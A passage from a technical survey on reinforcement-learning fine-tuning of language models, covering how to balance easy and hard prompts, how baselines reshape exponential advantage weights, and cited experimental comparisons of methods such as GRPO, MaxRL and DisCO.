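| Repair | Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 samples | Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 samples | InternVL2.5-4B, 8 samples | InternVL2.5-4B, 16 samples | Mean |
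|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of four | +0.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Repetition | +1.8 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.3 | +1.7 |
| Extra samples for failures | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Restarts from partial solutions | +1.4 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +0.4 | +1.7 |

Guo and colleagues report an average gain of 3.86 points, which matches the gain of the best repair in each column on test questions from the same source as the training data. Over all three tests, the best repair in each column gained 2.3 points on average.

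Repetition is a crude method, but it worked well, cutting the easiest level's share of the data from 51.1% to 24.8% and raising the hardest level's share from 1.5% to 6.6%. The hardest level stayed far below 20% because many of its questions had no correct answer to repeat.

Too much repetition can also hurt accuracy. When Guo and colleagues pooled 80 samples per question from five rounds, repeating answers to equalise the questions lowered Qwen's average accuracy from 41.3% to 39.0%. With 40 pooled samples per question, it raised InternVL's average accuracy from 49.7% to 51.5%.

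With the cap, 182 of Qwen's wrong answers on the test set contained no reasoning, compared with 36 under plain filtering and 34 under repetition. Restarts from partial solutions produced 153 such answers. In a separate experiment on correcting wrong answers, dropping training answers that lacked written reasoning raised average accuracy from 42.9% to 44.2%, so a length or reasoning check is a useful addition to the filter.

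Removing the questions that the model always solved didn't help either. Average accuracy was 41.3%, about the same as with plain filtering, and accuracy on questions like those in the training set fell by more than a point. Easy prompts may still deserve some weight, though less than filtering gives them.

### More samples for hard prompts

Sampling hard prompts more often gives the model new solutions instead of copies. *DART-Math* tested this by building three datasets from two sets of school and competition mathematics problems. The first aimed for 40 correct answers to every question, the second made the number of correct answers proportional to the question's difficulty, up to 192, and the third used ordinary filtering. Each had about 590,000 examples generated by the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the datasets differed mainly in how they divided the examples among the questions.

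Average accuracy over six mathematics tests, in per cent, was:

| Model trained | Ordinary filtering | Equal numbers | More for hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

This is the clearest evidence here that balance itself matters, at least for the two weaker models. The two stronger models gained only about a point, perhaps because they had already learned most of what they could from these questions. The dataset that favoured hard questions also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, by 0.6 to 1.4 points in all four models. The answers came from a separate, specially trained model, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that learn from their own samples.

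Adding a single correct answer for each hard question that had none in the ordinary filtered data made little difference on competition problems.

The project sampled about 150 million answers, which took roughly 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. Most of that computing went to the last few questions. About 5 million samples would have been enough to get 40 correct answers for 90% of the questions. Other researchers can reuse the finished datasets, but an engineer who wants fresh samples from the current model has to repeat the sampling every round.

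In *DAST*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a rule that needs less compute. They took three times as many samples for prompts with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.8, and five times as many for prompts below 0.4, including those with no correct answer so far. At a fixed dataset size, a balanced mix of difficulty levels worked better than one with more hard problems.

Xue and colleagues also addressed the shortening of answers by adding long worked examples, matched to the question's difficulty, to the sampling prompt. After one round of training on the resulting answers, a model scored 41.9% on the main tests. When every question got examples from a single difficulty level, the best score was 38.9%.

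If the total number of samples is fixed, extra attempts at hard prompts have to come from somewhere else. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HS-STAR*, used three of an average of eight samples per problem to estimate its difficulty, with help from a reward model that scored the reasoning. They then spent the rest on selected problems. After three rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven tests was:

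| Where the remaining samples went | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all problems | 45.7% |
| Only the easiest problems | 44.2% |
| Only the hardest problems | 42.2% |
| Only the problems in between | 47.5% |

By this measure, concentrating on the hardest problems was worse than doing nothing. But Xiong and colleagues trained with DPO, which needs a correct and a wrong answer to the same problem. Ten answers to either of the example prompts would give only one such pair without reusing an answer, while a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 would give about four. Filtered fine-tuning can use any correct answer, so sampling very hard problems might do less harm there. Their method also deliberately abandons problems that seem too hard to solve.

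### Hints

A hint makes a correct answer more likely, so the engineer needs fewer attempts. Ding and colleagues compared hints with plain extra sampling on questions that the model answered correctly less than half the time. For Llama2-7B, over the whole run, the results were:

| Method | Answers sampled | Questions with a correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight samples per question | 0.24 million | 52.6% | 21.5% |
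| Up to 64 extra samples | 1.11 million | 77.1% | 23.7% |
| Up to 128 extra samples | 1.67 million | 80.7% | 23.8% |
| Hint: the final answer | 0.37 million | 99.0% | 23.4% |
| Hint: a full human solution | 0.34 million | 99.9% | 24.3% |
| Hint: feedback from a larger model | 0.36 million | 96.3% | 25.0% |
| Hint: the first steps of a human solution | 0.38 million | 82.0% | 25.9% |

Raising the limit from 64 to 128 extra samples required another 560,000 answers and improved accuracy by only 0.1 points. Showing the model the first steps of a human solution, and revealing more after each failure, gave the best accuracy with less than a quarter of the samples.

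That hint also produced correct answers to the fewest questions of the four, so getting a correct answer to every question isn't a good goal in itself. When the model could see a full solution, it tended to skip steps, which probably made its answers worse training examples. Partial hints left more of the reasoning to the model.

The comparison favours hints in one respect, because they use human solutions or a 70-billion-parameter helper, while brute force needs only the final answers. Hints also change the behaviour policy μ. The model sees the hint when it writes each answer, then trains on that answer as a response to the question alone, so the tilted target can include solutions that the model would almost never find unaided. Restarting from the model's own partial solutions, as Guo and colleagues did, lacks this advantage because the model must first produce at least one correct answer.

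## Subtracting each prompt's mean reward

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) gives a response the weight exp(A/β), where A is its advantage. At β = 0.5, a correct answer gets a weight of 1.22 on the easy prompt, where its advantage is 0.1, and 6.05 on the hard prompt, where its advantage is 0.9. With raw rewards instead of advantages, correct answers to both prompts would get a weight of 7.39.

Subtracting the mean doesn't change the target for any single prompt, but it changes how much weight each prompt gets. At β = 0.5, the easy and hard prompts get nearly equal weight. At lower temperatures, the correction gives hard prompts more weight than easy ones, and they can dominate training.

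### From expected reward to expected improvement

Peng and colleagues derived AWR for simulated robots. Instead of the expected reward J(π), they maximise the improvement over the behaviour policy, J(π) − J(μ). If V(x) is the expected reward of μ on prompt x, the improvement is

J(π) − J(μ) = average over x of Σ π(y|x) ( r(x,y) − V(x) )

For a robot, this requires an approximation because a new policy leads to new states. Peng and colleagues average over the states that μ visited, which is accurate only while π stays close to μ. The formula is exact for a fixed set of single prompts.

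They then limit the average KL divergence from μ, with β as the Lagrange multiplier for the limit. The solution is the tilted target again, with the advantage in the exponent:

π*(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) − V(x))/β ) / Z_V(x)

Fitting a network to this target requires the weight exp((r − V)/β)/Z_V(x), but the practical loss doesn't divide by Z_V(x).

The baseline has an effect only because AWR omits the division by Z_V(x). V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the factor exp(−V(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and Z_V(x). If the division were kept, this factor would cancel, and AWR and reward-weighted regression (RWR) would be the same method.

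A robot rarely visits the same state twice, so there is no group of actions to average over. Peng and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict V from the state by minimising its squared error on the observed returns. In each round they add about 2,000 new samples to a buffer of the latest 50,000, then take 200 gradient steps on the value network and 1,000 on the policy, in batches of 256. The policy steps amount to about five passes over the buffer, enough for the total weights to matter. They also cap the weights, because an occasional very large weight can make the gradient explode.

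AWR beat RWR on each of six standard control tasks, often by a wide margin. For example, its final return on a simulated two-legged walker was 5,813, compared with 406 for RWR. AWR also reuses old samples and estimates returns differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the baseline. But when Peng and colleagues removed only the baseline from AWR, performance fell noticeably. They rank the baseline and the reuse of old samples as the two most important components.

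That is the clearest evidence for centring exponential weights, but part of the benefit may be specific to robots. If raw returns are large, many weights can hit the cap, and good and bad actions at the cap count equally. With rewards of 1 and 0 at β = 0.5, no weight would reach a cap of 20.

### The group mean as a baseline

With ten responses to every prompt, an engineer can use the group's mean reward in place of V and skip the second network. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, do this for language models, with fresh samples in each round and an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the pseudocode given earlier, only the weight function changes. At β = 0.5 the weights are:

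| Prompt | Correct answer, raw | Wrong answer, raw | Correct answer, centred | Wrong answer, centred | Total for ten, raw | Total for ten, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7.39 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.17 | 67.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard | 7.39 | 1 | 6.05 | 0.82 | 16.4 | 13.4 |

The easy prompt's share of the total weight falls from 80% to 45%. The overall scale also falls, from 83.9 to 24.6, so comparing the two weightings fairly requires tuning the learning rate separately for each.

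Some commercial fine-tuning services accept only unweighted examples. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* gives a workaround for linear weights, which is to repeat each example, rounding the number of copies up or down at random so that the average equals the weight. A response with a weight of 6.05 usually goes into the training file six times, but seven times with probability 0.05. One with a weight of 0.17 goes in once with probability 0.17 and is otherwise left out. The method works equally well for centred exponential weights.

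### The target stays the same

The calculation works for any baseline b(x) that is the same for every response to a prompt. Since exp((r − b)/β) = exp(−b/β) exp(r/β), subtracting b multiplies all of the prompt's weights by one number. Their ratios don't change, so the targets at β = 0.5 are still pass rates of 0.985 and 0.45. The total prompt weight changes to

W_b(x) = exp(−b(x)/β) W(x)

where W(x) is the total under raw weights. A per-prompt baseline in the exponent is therefore purely a way of moving training effort between prompts. (This is special to weighted log-likelihood. In losses that fit log-probabilities to advantages by regression, as Sakhi and colleagues show, a baseline does change the target.)

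Prompts with nearly equal total weights can still affect the update differently. In the first step on fresh samples, raw weights give every prompt's ∇p the same coefficient, 6.39 at β = 0.5. Centring multiplies that coefficient by exp(−p/β), which gives 1.06 for the easy prompt and 5.23 for the hard one. The first step therefore weights a gain in the hard prompt's pass rate about five times as heavily as an equal gain in the easy prompt's.

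### The bias can reverse

With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is p, and the centred total weight is

W(p) = exp(−p/β) ( 1 − p + p·exp(1/β) )

The two factors pull in opposite directions. The bracket is the raw total, which rises with the pass rate, while exp(−p/β) falls with it.

| β | W at p = 0.9 | W at p = 0.5 | W at p = 0.1 | Pass rate with the largest W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.46 |
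| 1 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.54 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 1.35 | 3.76 | 4.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 74 | 811 | 0.10 |

With centring at β = 0.5, no prompt counts more than 1.61 times as much as another, compared with up to 7.39 times with raw weights. At β = 0.1, centring reverses the bias and makes it much larger, from nine to one in favour of the easy prompt to 331 to one in favour of the hard prompt.

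To find the peak, take the logarithm of W and set its derivative with respect to p to zero:

−1/β + ( exp(1/β) − 1 ) / ( 1 + p( exp(1/β) − 1 ) ) = 0

Solving for p gives

p = β − 1/( exp(1/β) − 1 )

At high temperatures the peak is close to a pass rate of one half. At low temperatures the second term vanishes and the peak is almost exactly at p = β, so sharper weights shift the emphasis toward harder prompts. At β = 0.1 the hard prompt in the example is right at the peak.

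Capping the weights hides this problem. At β = 0.1, the one correct answer to the hard prompt has a centred weight of about 8,100. Capping it at 20 brings the group's total down to 23.3, close to the easy group's 24.5. But the cap also lowers the hard prompt's target pass rate from 0.9996 to 0.86, because it shrinks the correct answer's weight and leaves the wrong answers' weights unchanged. The easy prompt's largest weight is only 2.7, so its target stays the same, and the cap in effect raises the temperature only for hard prompts.

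### A baseline that equalises the prompts

To give every prompt the same total weight, choose b(x) so that exp(−b/β) cancels W(x). The solution is the log-mean-exp baseline:

b(x) = β log( mean of exp(r/β) over the prompt's responses )

Subtracting β times the log of the prompt's mean weight from each reward makes W equal to 1 for every prompt at every temperature. Dividing each weight by its group's mean weight does the same thing and is usually easier to code. Then adding β log c(x) to every reward for the prompt would set W to any chosen value c(x) instead.

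The mean reward is the first term in an expansion of this baseline:

β log( mean of exp(r/β) ) = mean of r + (variance of r)/(2β) + smaller terms when β is large

Subtracting the mean alone therefore leaves log W roughly equal to the variance divided by 2β². With rewards of 1 and 0, the variance is p(1 − p), so the centred weights favour pass rates near one half when β is large. As β falls, the later terms grow and the log-mean-exp baseline rises from the mean toward the best reward in the group. On the hard prompt, the baseline is 0.13 at β = 2, 0.25 at β = 0.5 and 0.77 at β = 0.1. In the last case, subtracting the mean reward of 0.1 removes far too little, so the hard prompt gets a weight of 811.

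The log-mean-exp baseline is never smaller than the mean, so centred totals are never below 1. They equal 1 only when all the responses receive the same reward.

In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) study the same replacement of the log-mean-exp with the mean in the regression loss used for the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. They also find it accurate only at high temperatures.

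Some methods give every prompt the same total weight without needing a baseline. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025), which trains small models on scored answers, applies a softmax to each group's advantages, so that every group's weights add up to 1. Subtracting the mean first doesn't change these weights, because the softmax cancels it. Sanokowski and colleagues normalise the weights in the same way over the actions they sample for each robot state.

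### When one prompt gains at the other's expense

The baseline only shifts training effort between prompts, so its effect is clearest when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another. Suppose the model has two methods, A and B, and a single shared parameter sets how often it uses A on every prompt, starting at 90%. Method A always solves the easy prompt and never solves the hard one, and B does the reverse, so the pass rates again start at 0.9 and 0.1.

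On the easy prompt, the target share of A is 0.985. On the hard prompt it is 0.549, because B's target share there is 0.451. The best single value is the average of the two targets, weighted by W:

| β | Raw weights | Mean-centred | Log-mean-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| 0.25 | 0.900 | 0.347 | 0.570 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.003 | 0.500 |

Raw weights leave the model unchanged at every temperature, because using method A more often helps the easy prompt exactly as much as it hurts the hard one, so the average pass rate is always one half. Equal totals move the model toward an even split. Mean-centring has about the same effect at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 it nearly eliminates method A, and the easy prompt's pass rate falls from 0.9 to 0.003.

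Average accuracy can't say which of these results is best, because it is one half in all of them. It can if one kind of prompt is more common. At β = 0.5, the average pass rates are:

| Training prompts | Before training | Raw weights | Mean-centred | Log-mean-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two easy for each hard | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.613 |
| Two hard for each easy | 0.367 | 0.386 | 0.441 | 0.435 |

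Centring helps a lot when most prompts are hard, but lowers the average pass rate when they aren't. RWR's guarantee about the average pass rate doesn't hold for centred weights, because minimizing their loss trades some performance on easy prompts for gains on hard ones.

### Habits that go with difficulty

Weighting by raw reward can also discourage a useful behaviour. Yi and Song (2026) prove in *HARNESSMDP* that a behaviour can be associated with lower rewards across a whole dataset and still gain weight once each task's mean reward is subtracted. This usually happens because the behaviour is more common on hard tasks.

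To see this in the running example, suppose the model checks its work in one of the ten easy answers and five of the ten hard ones:

| Prompt | Answers with a check | Answers without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 1 correct | 8 of 9 correct |
| Hard | 1 of 5 correct | 0 of 5 correct |
| Both | 2 of 6 correct | 8 of 14 correct |

Answers that include checking are correct more often within each prompt, but less often overall. Suppose one shared parameter sets the same checking rate for every prompt. Plain supervised training on all twenty answers would set the rate to 30%. At β = 0.5, raw weights lower it to 22%, because most of the highly weighted answers come from the easy prompt, where the model seldom checks. Mean-centring raises it to 43%, and the log-mean-exp baseline to 40%.

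This is a better argument for centring than the competition between A and B, because checking more often would help on both prompts. The argument depends on the model being unable to tell the prompts apart, since a model that could learn a separate checking rate for each prompt would check more on both under any of these weightings.

### Estimating the mean from a few samples

So far we have treated the baseline as exact, but in practice it is estimated from a handful of samples. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Shrinking the Variance* that even large training runs often use 16 or fewer responses per prompt. For a hard prompt with a true mean reward of 0.1, the mean of ten samples has a standard deviation of 0.095. A baseline error of 0.1 multiplies all the prompt's weights by 0.82 or 1.22 at β = 0.5, and by 0.37 or 2.7 at β = 0.1, depending on whether the baseline is too high or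 too low.

Luck matters even more at low temperatures, because the group's rewards set both the baseline and the raw weights. Two prompts can both have a true pass rate of 0.1, yet one yields a single correct answer in ten samples and the other yields none. Their centred totals are 1.34 and 1 at β = 0.5, but 811 and 1 at β = 0.1.

The group mean also includes the response's own reward, which weakens the training signal. Consider a large set of prompts that all have a pass rate of 0.1, and suppose the model can't tell them apart and so learns one pass rate for them all. With the true mean as the baseline, the learned pass rate at β = 0.5 is 0.45. With baselines estimated from the groups it is:

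| Responses per prompt | Group mean | Log-mean-exp of the group | Leave-one-out mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

A group with several correct answers has a high mean, which reduces the weight of those answers. A group with no correct answers has a mean of zero, so its wrong answers get a weight of 1 instead of the 0.82 they would get with the true mean. The effect is tiny on easy prompts. For example, with ten responses, the log-mean-exp baseline lowers the learned pass rate from 0.985 to 0.984.

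Subtracting the leave-one-out mean avoids the problem. It only multiplies the advantages in a group of G responses by G/(G − 1), so within the group it has the same effect inside the exponential as lowering the temperature from β to β(G − 1)/G. With ten responses, a temperature of 0.5 becomes 0.45, and the hard group's own target rises from 0.45 to 0.51. The sharper target within each group exactly offsets the loss across groups.

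If removing duplicates leaves some groups with four responses and others with ten, leave-one-out gives them different temperatures, 0.375 and 0.45.

A leave-one-out version of the log-mean-exp baseline also brings the learned pass rate back to 0.45 across many similar prompts, but within a single group it isn't a simple change of temperature. It multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 12.6 in the hard group and 8.2 in the easy one, instead of 7.39 in both. It also no longer gives every group the same total weight, so the whole-group baseline is the better choice when the totals must be exactly equal.

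### Borrowing from other prompts

Zeng and colleagues reduce the noise by pulling each prompt's mean toward the mean for the whole batch:

b(x) = (1 − λ) × (prompt mean) + λ × (batch mean)

The λ that minimises the squared error is v/(v + s), where v is the average sampling variance of the prompt means and s is the variance of the true pass rates across prompts. In the running example the pass rates are far apart, so λ is only 0.03. If half the prompts had a pass rate of 0.1 and half 0.3, with four responses per prompt, λ would be 0.79. The version used in training computes the prompt mean without the response's own reward and the batch mean without the prompt itself, so the baseline stays independent of the reward it corrects.

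They tested this in policy-gradient training on mathematics problems, with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four responses per question. It reduced the noise in the gradient, and the models did better than with an ordinary leave-one-out baseline. Policy-gradient training is a favourable case because the baseline affects only the noise.

With exponential weights, λ also changes the balance between prompts. At λ = 1, every prompt has the same baseline, which multiplies all the weights in the batch by the same constant and so restores raw reward weighting. At λ = 0, the weights are fully centred. In the running example at β = 0.5, the easy and hard prompts have equal totals at λ = 0.12. A shrunken baseline may still help when groups are small, but it will probably restore part of the bias toward easy prompts.

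### Dividing by the standard deviation

Inside an exponential, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation σ does change the target, because it gives each prompt its own temperature, βσ. With rewards of 1 and 0, σ is the square root of p(1 − p), which is smallest for prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. At β = 0.5:

| Pass rate | σ | Effective temperature | Target, centred only | Target, centred and divided by σ |
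|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.985 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Almost 1 |

A higher β would make all these targets less extreme, but the temperatures would still differ between prompts. The division also again strongly favors hard prompts, giving the hard prompt a total weight of 40.8 and the easy prompt 1.75.

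Dividing by σ causes more trouble when rewards are graded. If nine responses to a prompt are rated 0.70 and the tenth is rated 0.71, the division makes that 0.01 difference count as much as the difference between right and wrong. The top response gets 786 times the weight of each of the others, even if the extra 0.01 is only noise in the judge's ratings. Even for policy gradients, Zeng and colleagues leave out this division, citing findings that it biases the objective without improving results.

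Dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch is much safer, because all the prompts in the batch have the same temperature, although it can change between batches. He and colleagues do this after subtracting the group means.

### Experiments with language models

No published experiment seems to compare raw and mean-centred exponential weights on a language model with everything else held fixed. The earlier comparison of ReFit and SWiFt comes closest for linear weights, but SWiFt divides by the standard deviation as well as subtracting the mean.

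He and colleagues show that centred exponential weights can work well. They trained Qwen2-7B on ratings from a larger model and asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare its answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method's best checkpoint won:

| Task | Centred exponential weights | Training on the best of four | Policy gradient with leave-one-out baseline |
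|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | 98.3 | 98.1 | 80.2 |
| Helpfulness | 92.7 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| Harmlessness | 85.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |

Training on the best of four answers keeps one answer per prompt, so it already gives prompts equal influence. The gains over this method must come from something other than equalizing prompts, such as the weighting of answers within each prompt or the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

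The weights in this experiment were also close to keep-or-drop. With standardised advantages, a temperature of 0.05 and a cap of 20, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, if we ignore the adjustment for the starting model. One 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05.

He and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt on the helpfulness task. With a single response, which has no group to be compared with, they describe the method as becoming reward-weighted. It still performed almost as well as with larger groups. This comparison comes closest to testing raw weights, and it gives no sign that centring matters much. But it changes the number of responses as well as the baseline, and training took only four gradient steps on each batch of fresh samples, so the imbalance had little time to build up. Helpfulness ratings may also differ less from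 prompt to prompt than pass rates on mathematics problems.

Yi and Song trained a small controller around a language model that they left unchanged. At each step, the controller chooses one of seven operations, such as retrieving information, drafting, checking or submitting. They collected complete runs on each task and, because tasks differ in difficulty, subtracted the task's mean score from each run's score to get an advantage A. In training, every decision in a run had the same weight, exp(A/β).

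They tested the controller in eight settings, each with 20 held-out tasks. Accuracy rose from 33.7% to 51.9% on an adapted customer-service benchmark, from 41.5% to 54.7% on database questions, and from 71.2% to 81.2% on coding. In the other five settings, the change was between −1.3 and +2.6 points. They measured the coding result after recalibrating the scoring, because the original rubric left little room for improvement.

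The controller also learned to check its work more often, although checking earned no reward of its own. Across six of the settings, the number of runs with a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080. In the research setting, however, premature submissions rose by 25 percentage points and accuracy didn't improve.

In all eight settings, the weighted controller beat one trained to imitate the same runs without weights, by 1.8 to 18.3 points, which is good evidence that weighting runs by their scores helps. Yi and Song didn't train a controller on uncentred scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from subtracting the task mean.

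## How much weight each level of difficulty should get

Calling the preference for easy prompts a bias requires some idea of how weight should be divided between easy and hard prompts. If the goal is the highest average pass rate, raw weights are already suitable, at least for the first step on fresh samples. Favouring hard prompts from the start makes sense only if a gain on a hard prompt is worth more than an equal gain on an easy one.

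### One factor per prompt

With rewards of 1 and 0, the average update of many methods on fresh samples has the form

average over x of k(p(x)) ∇p(x)

where the factor k depends only on the prompt's pass rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that this is gradient ascent on the average of some increasing function h(p), whose slope is k. A factor of 1 maximises the average of p. A factor of 1/p maximises the average of log p, the maximum-likelihood objective. With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p.

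The factor alone doesn't give the size of the update, because ∇p also depends on p. It equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average gradient of log π over correct answers and the average over wrong ones. In the toy model with one parameter for the log-odds of success, that difference is 1, so the size of the update is k(p) × p(1 − p):

| Method | Factor at p = 0.1 | Factor at 0.5 | Factor at 0.9 | Size at p = 0.1 | Size at 0.5 | Size at 0.9 |
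|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Maximum likelihood | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Equal sizes | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential, mean-centred, β = 0.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Exponential, log-mean-exp, β = 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, since the learning rate can rescale the whole row.

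*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that GRPO emphasises prompts with very low or very high pass rates, while *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says that it neglects them. Both are right, because *CurveRL* is describing the factor and *DisCO* the size, which are shown in the two halves of the table.

### The case for maximum likelihood

Ordinary supervised training of an image classifier maximises the average log-probability of the right label. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right label would instead maximise the average probability. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that people maximise average probability in reasoning tasks only because the average log-probability is hard to compute there.

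They compared the policy gradient with MaxRL, their approximation to maximum likelihood, on ImageNet, a standard image-labelling task. The policy gradient made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 samples per image, while MaxRL closely followed ordinary supervised training when it had enough samples. With 1,000 possible labels, an untrained network has a pass rate p of about 0.001, so the factor 1/p makes the early updates about a thousand times larger.

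Maximum likelihood also rewards solving a problem at least once in several attempts. The logarithm can be written as

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

where (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Raising log p therefore raises pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for every k at once. The ordinary objective keeps only the first term.

To estimate the gradient of log p, one can average ∇ log π over a prompt's correct answers and skip prompts that have none. This is the first step of filtered fine-tuning when every prompt with a kept answer counts equally. With N samples per prompt, the average factor is

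(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p

which never exceeds N. With ten samples it is 6.5 on the hard prompt instead of 10, and 9.6 instead of 100 on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01. Extra samples therefore change the objective as well as reducing the noise. MaxRL also subtracts the average gradient over all the answers, which makes the advantage (r − mean)/mean.

In experiments on mazes, MaxRL with four samples per maze did better than a policy gradient with a factor of 1 and 128 samples per maze. On GSM8K, with a 360-million-parameter model and a fixed set of questions, MaxRL was slower at first. The policy gradient and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30, so a short run might not show the benefit.

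Tajwar and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics. The MaxRL models had single-attempt accuracy similar to or better than that of the GRPO models. They also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than the GRPO models to solve a given share of the problems at least once, assuming a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempts.

The statistical argument is weaker than these results. Davis and Recht note that log p is an ordinary likelihood only when a question has a single correct response, and they see no reason to prefer any transformation of p over p itself. Sun and colleagues add that the classical theory of maximum likelihood assumes a fixed population of data, while a policy in training generates its own. If a model could reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt, all these objectives would have the same best policy, so the choice between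 them matters only when training falls short of that.

### When favouring hard prompts helped

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared several weighting factors on four tasks. Favouring hard prompts helped when the model could barely do the task at first. A 3-billion-parameter base model began with 2.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles and reached about 80% with weights that favoured hard prompts, compared with about 74% for GRPO and the ordinary policy gradient. On GSM8K, where a different base model started at 1.3%, the gain over GRPO was small.

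The choice of method made no meaningful difference for two models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason. On MATH, for example, every method raised the score from 38% to between 53% and 56%.

On the puzzles, all the methods performed about equally until accuracy reached 74%. Many prompts still had low pass rates at that point, and only the weightings that favoured those prompts kept raising accuracy. On MATH, by contrast, few prompts had pass rates just above zero.

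One of the successful weightings, a fairly mild one, gave every prompt with a pass rate below one half an update of size 0.5 and matched GRPO above that, so the hard prompt got 0.5 instead of 0.3. Giving all prompts updates of equal size did no better than GRPO, which suggests that hard prompts needed more influence than easy ones and that larger updates for both were not enough.

Two details limit what this implies for weighted log-likelihood. First, the successful methods also made the answers in all-wrong groups less likely, which positive weights can't do. Removing this feature from the mild weighting lowered its accuracy, though it still beat GRPO. (In experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, however, ignoring all-wrong groups worked better.) Second, when Heckel and colleagues used the factor 1/p but trained only on correct answers, the result was much worse than with any other method,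 including GRPO. Apart from the all-wrong groups, the average update is the same, so the extra noise is probably the cause.

They also offer a theory of when the factor should favour hard prompts. In their model, a prompt's pass rate p rises at a speed proportional to the factor k(p) times p(1 − p). The area under k between the starting and final pass rates is fixed, so that no method gains an advantage just by taking bigger steps. If the aim is to reach the final pass rate in the fewest updates, GRPO's factor is best. But at a low pass rate, it takes about 1/p samples to find one success. Counting these samples changes the best factor to 1/(p√(1 − p)).

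Applying their formulas to prompts that must reach a pass rate of 0.9 gives these sampling costs, relative to the best factor:

| Factor | Starting from 0.1 | Starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 3.31 |
| 1/√(p(1 − p)), as in GRPO | 1.11 | 1.55 |
| 1/p | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 1/(p√(1 − p)) | 1 | 1 |

The choice hardly matters for a prompt like the hard one in the example but matters a lot for one ten times harder, which fits the experiments. However, the model treats each prompt separately, so it can't be used to decide how much accuracy on easy prompts is worth giving up.

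### Removing GRPO's difficulty weighting

Li and colleagues consider GRPO's small updates on very hard and very easy questions a flaw. They argue that training should not waste the chance to learn from a question the model answers correctly one time in ten, and that the model still has a mistake to fix when it is right nine times in ten. By their measure, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as some GRPO variants do, makes the imbalance worse, because the size of the update changes from √(p(1 − p)) to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of correct answers.

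They tested the idea by removing the weight from GRPO, which gives the equal sizes in the table above. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then more quickly increased the number of training questions it always solved and reduced the number it always failed. The full DisCO method beat GRPO by an average of 7% on six benchmarks, but it also drops GRPO's clipping, limits the KL divergence differently and corrects for groups with few correct answers, so that gain can't be credited to the weighting. Removing the weight brought no benefit on Heckel and colleagues' puzzles.

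### Weighting by rank

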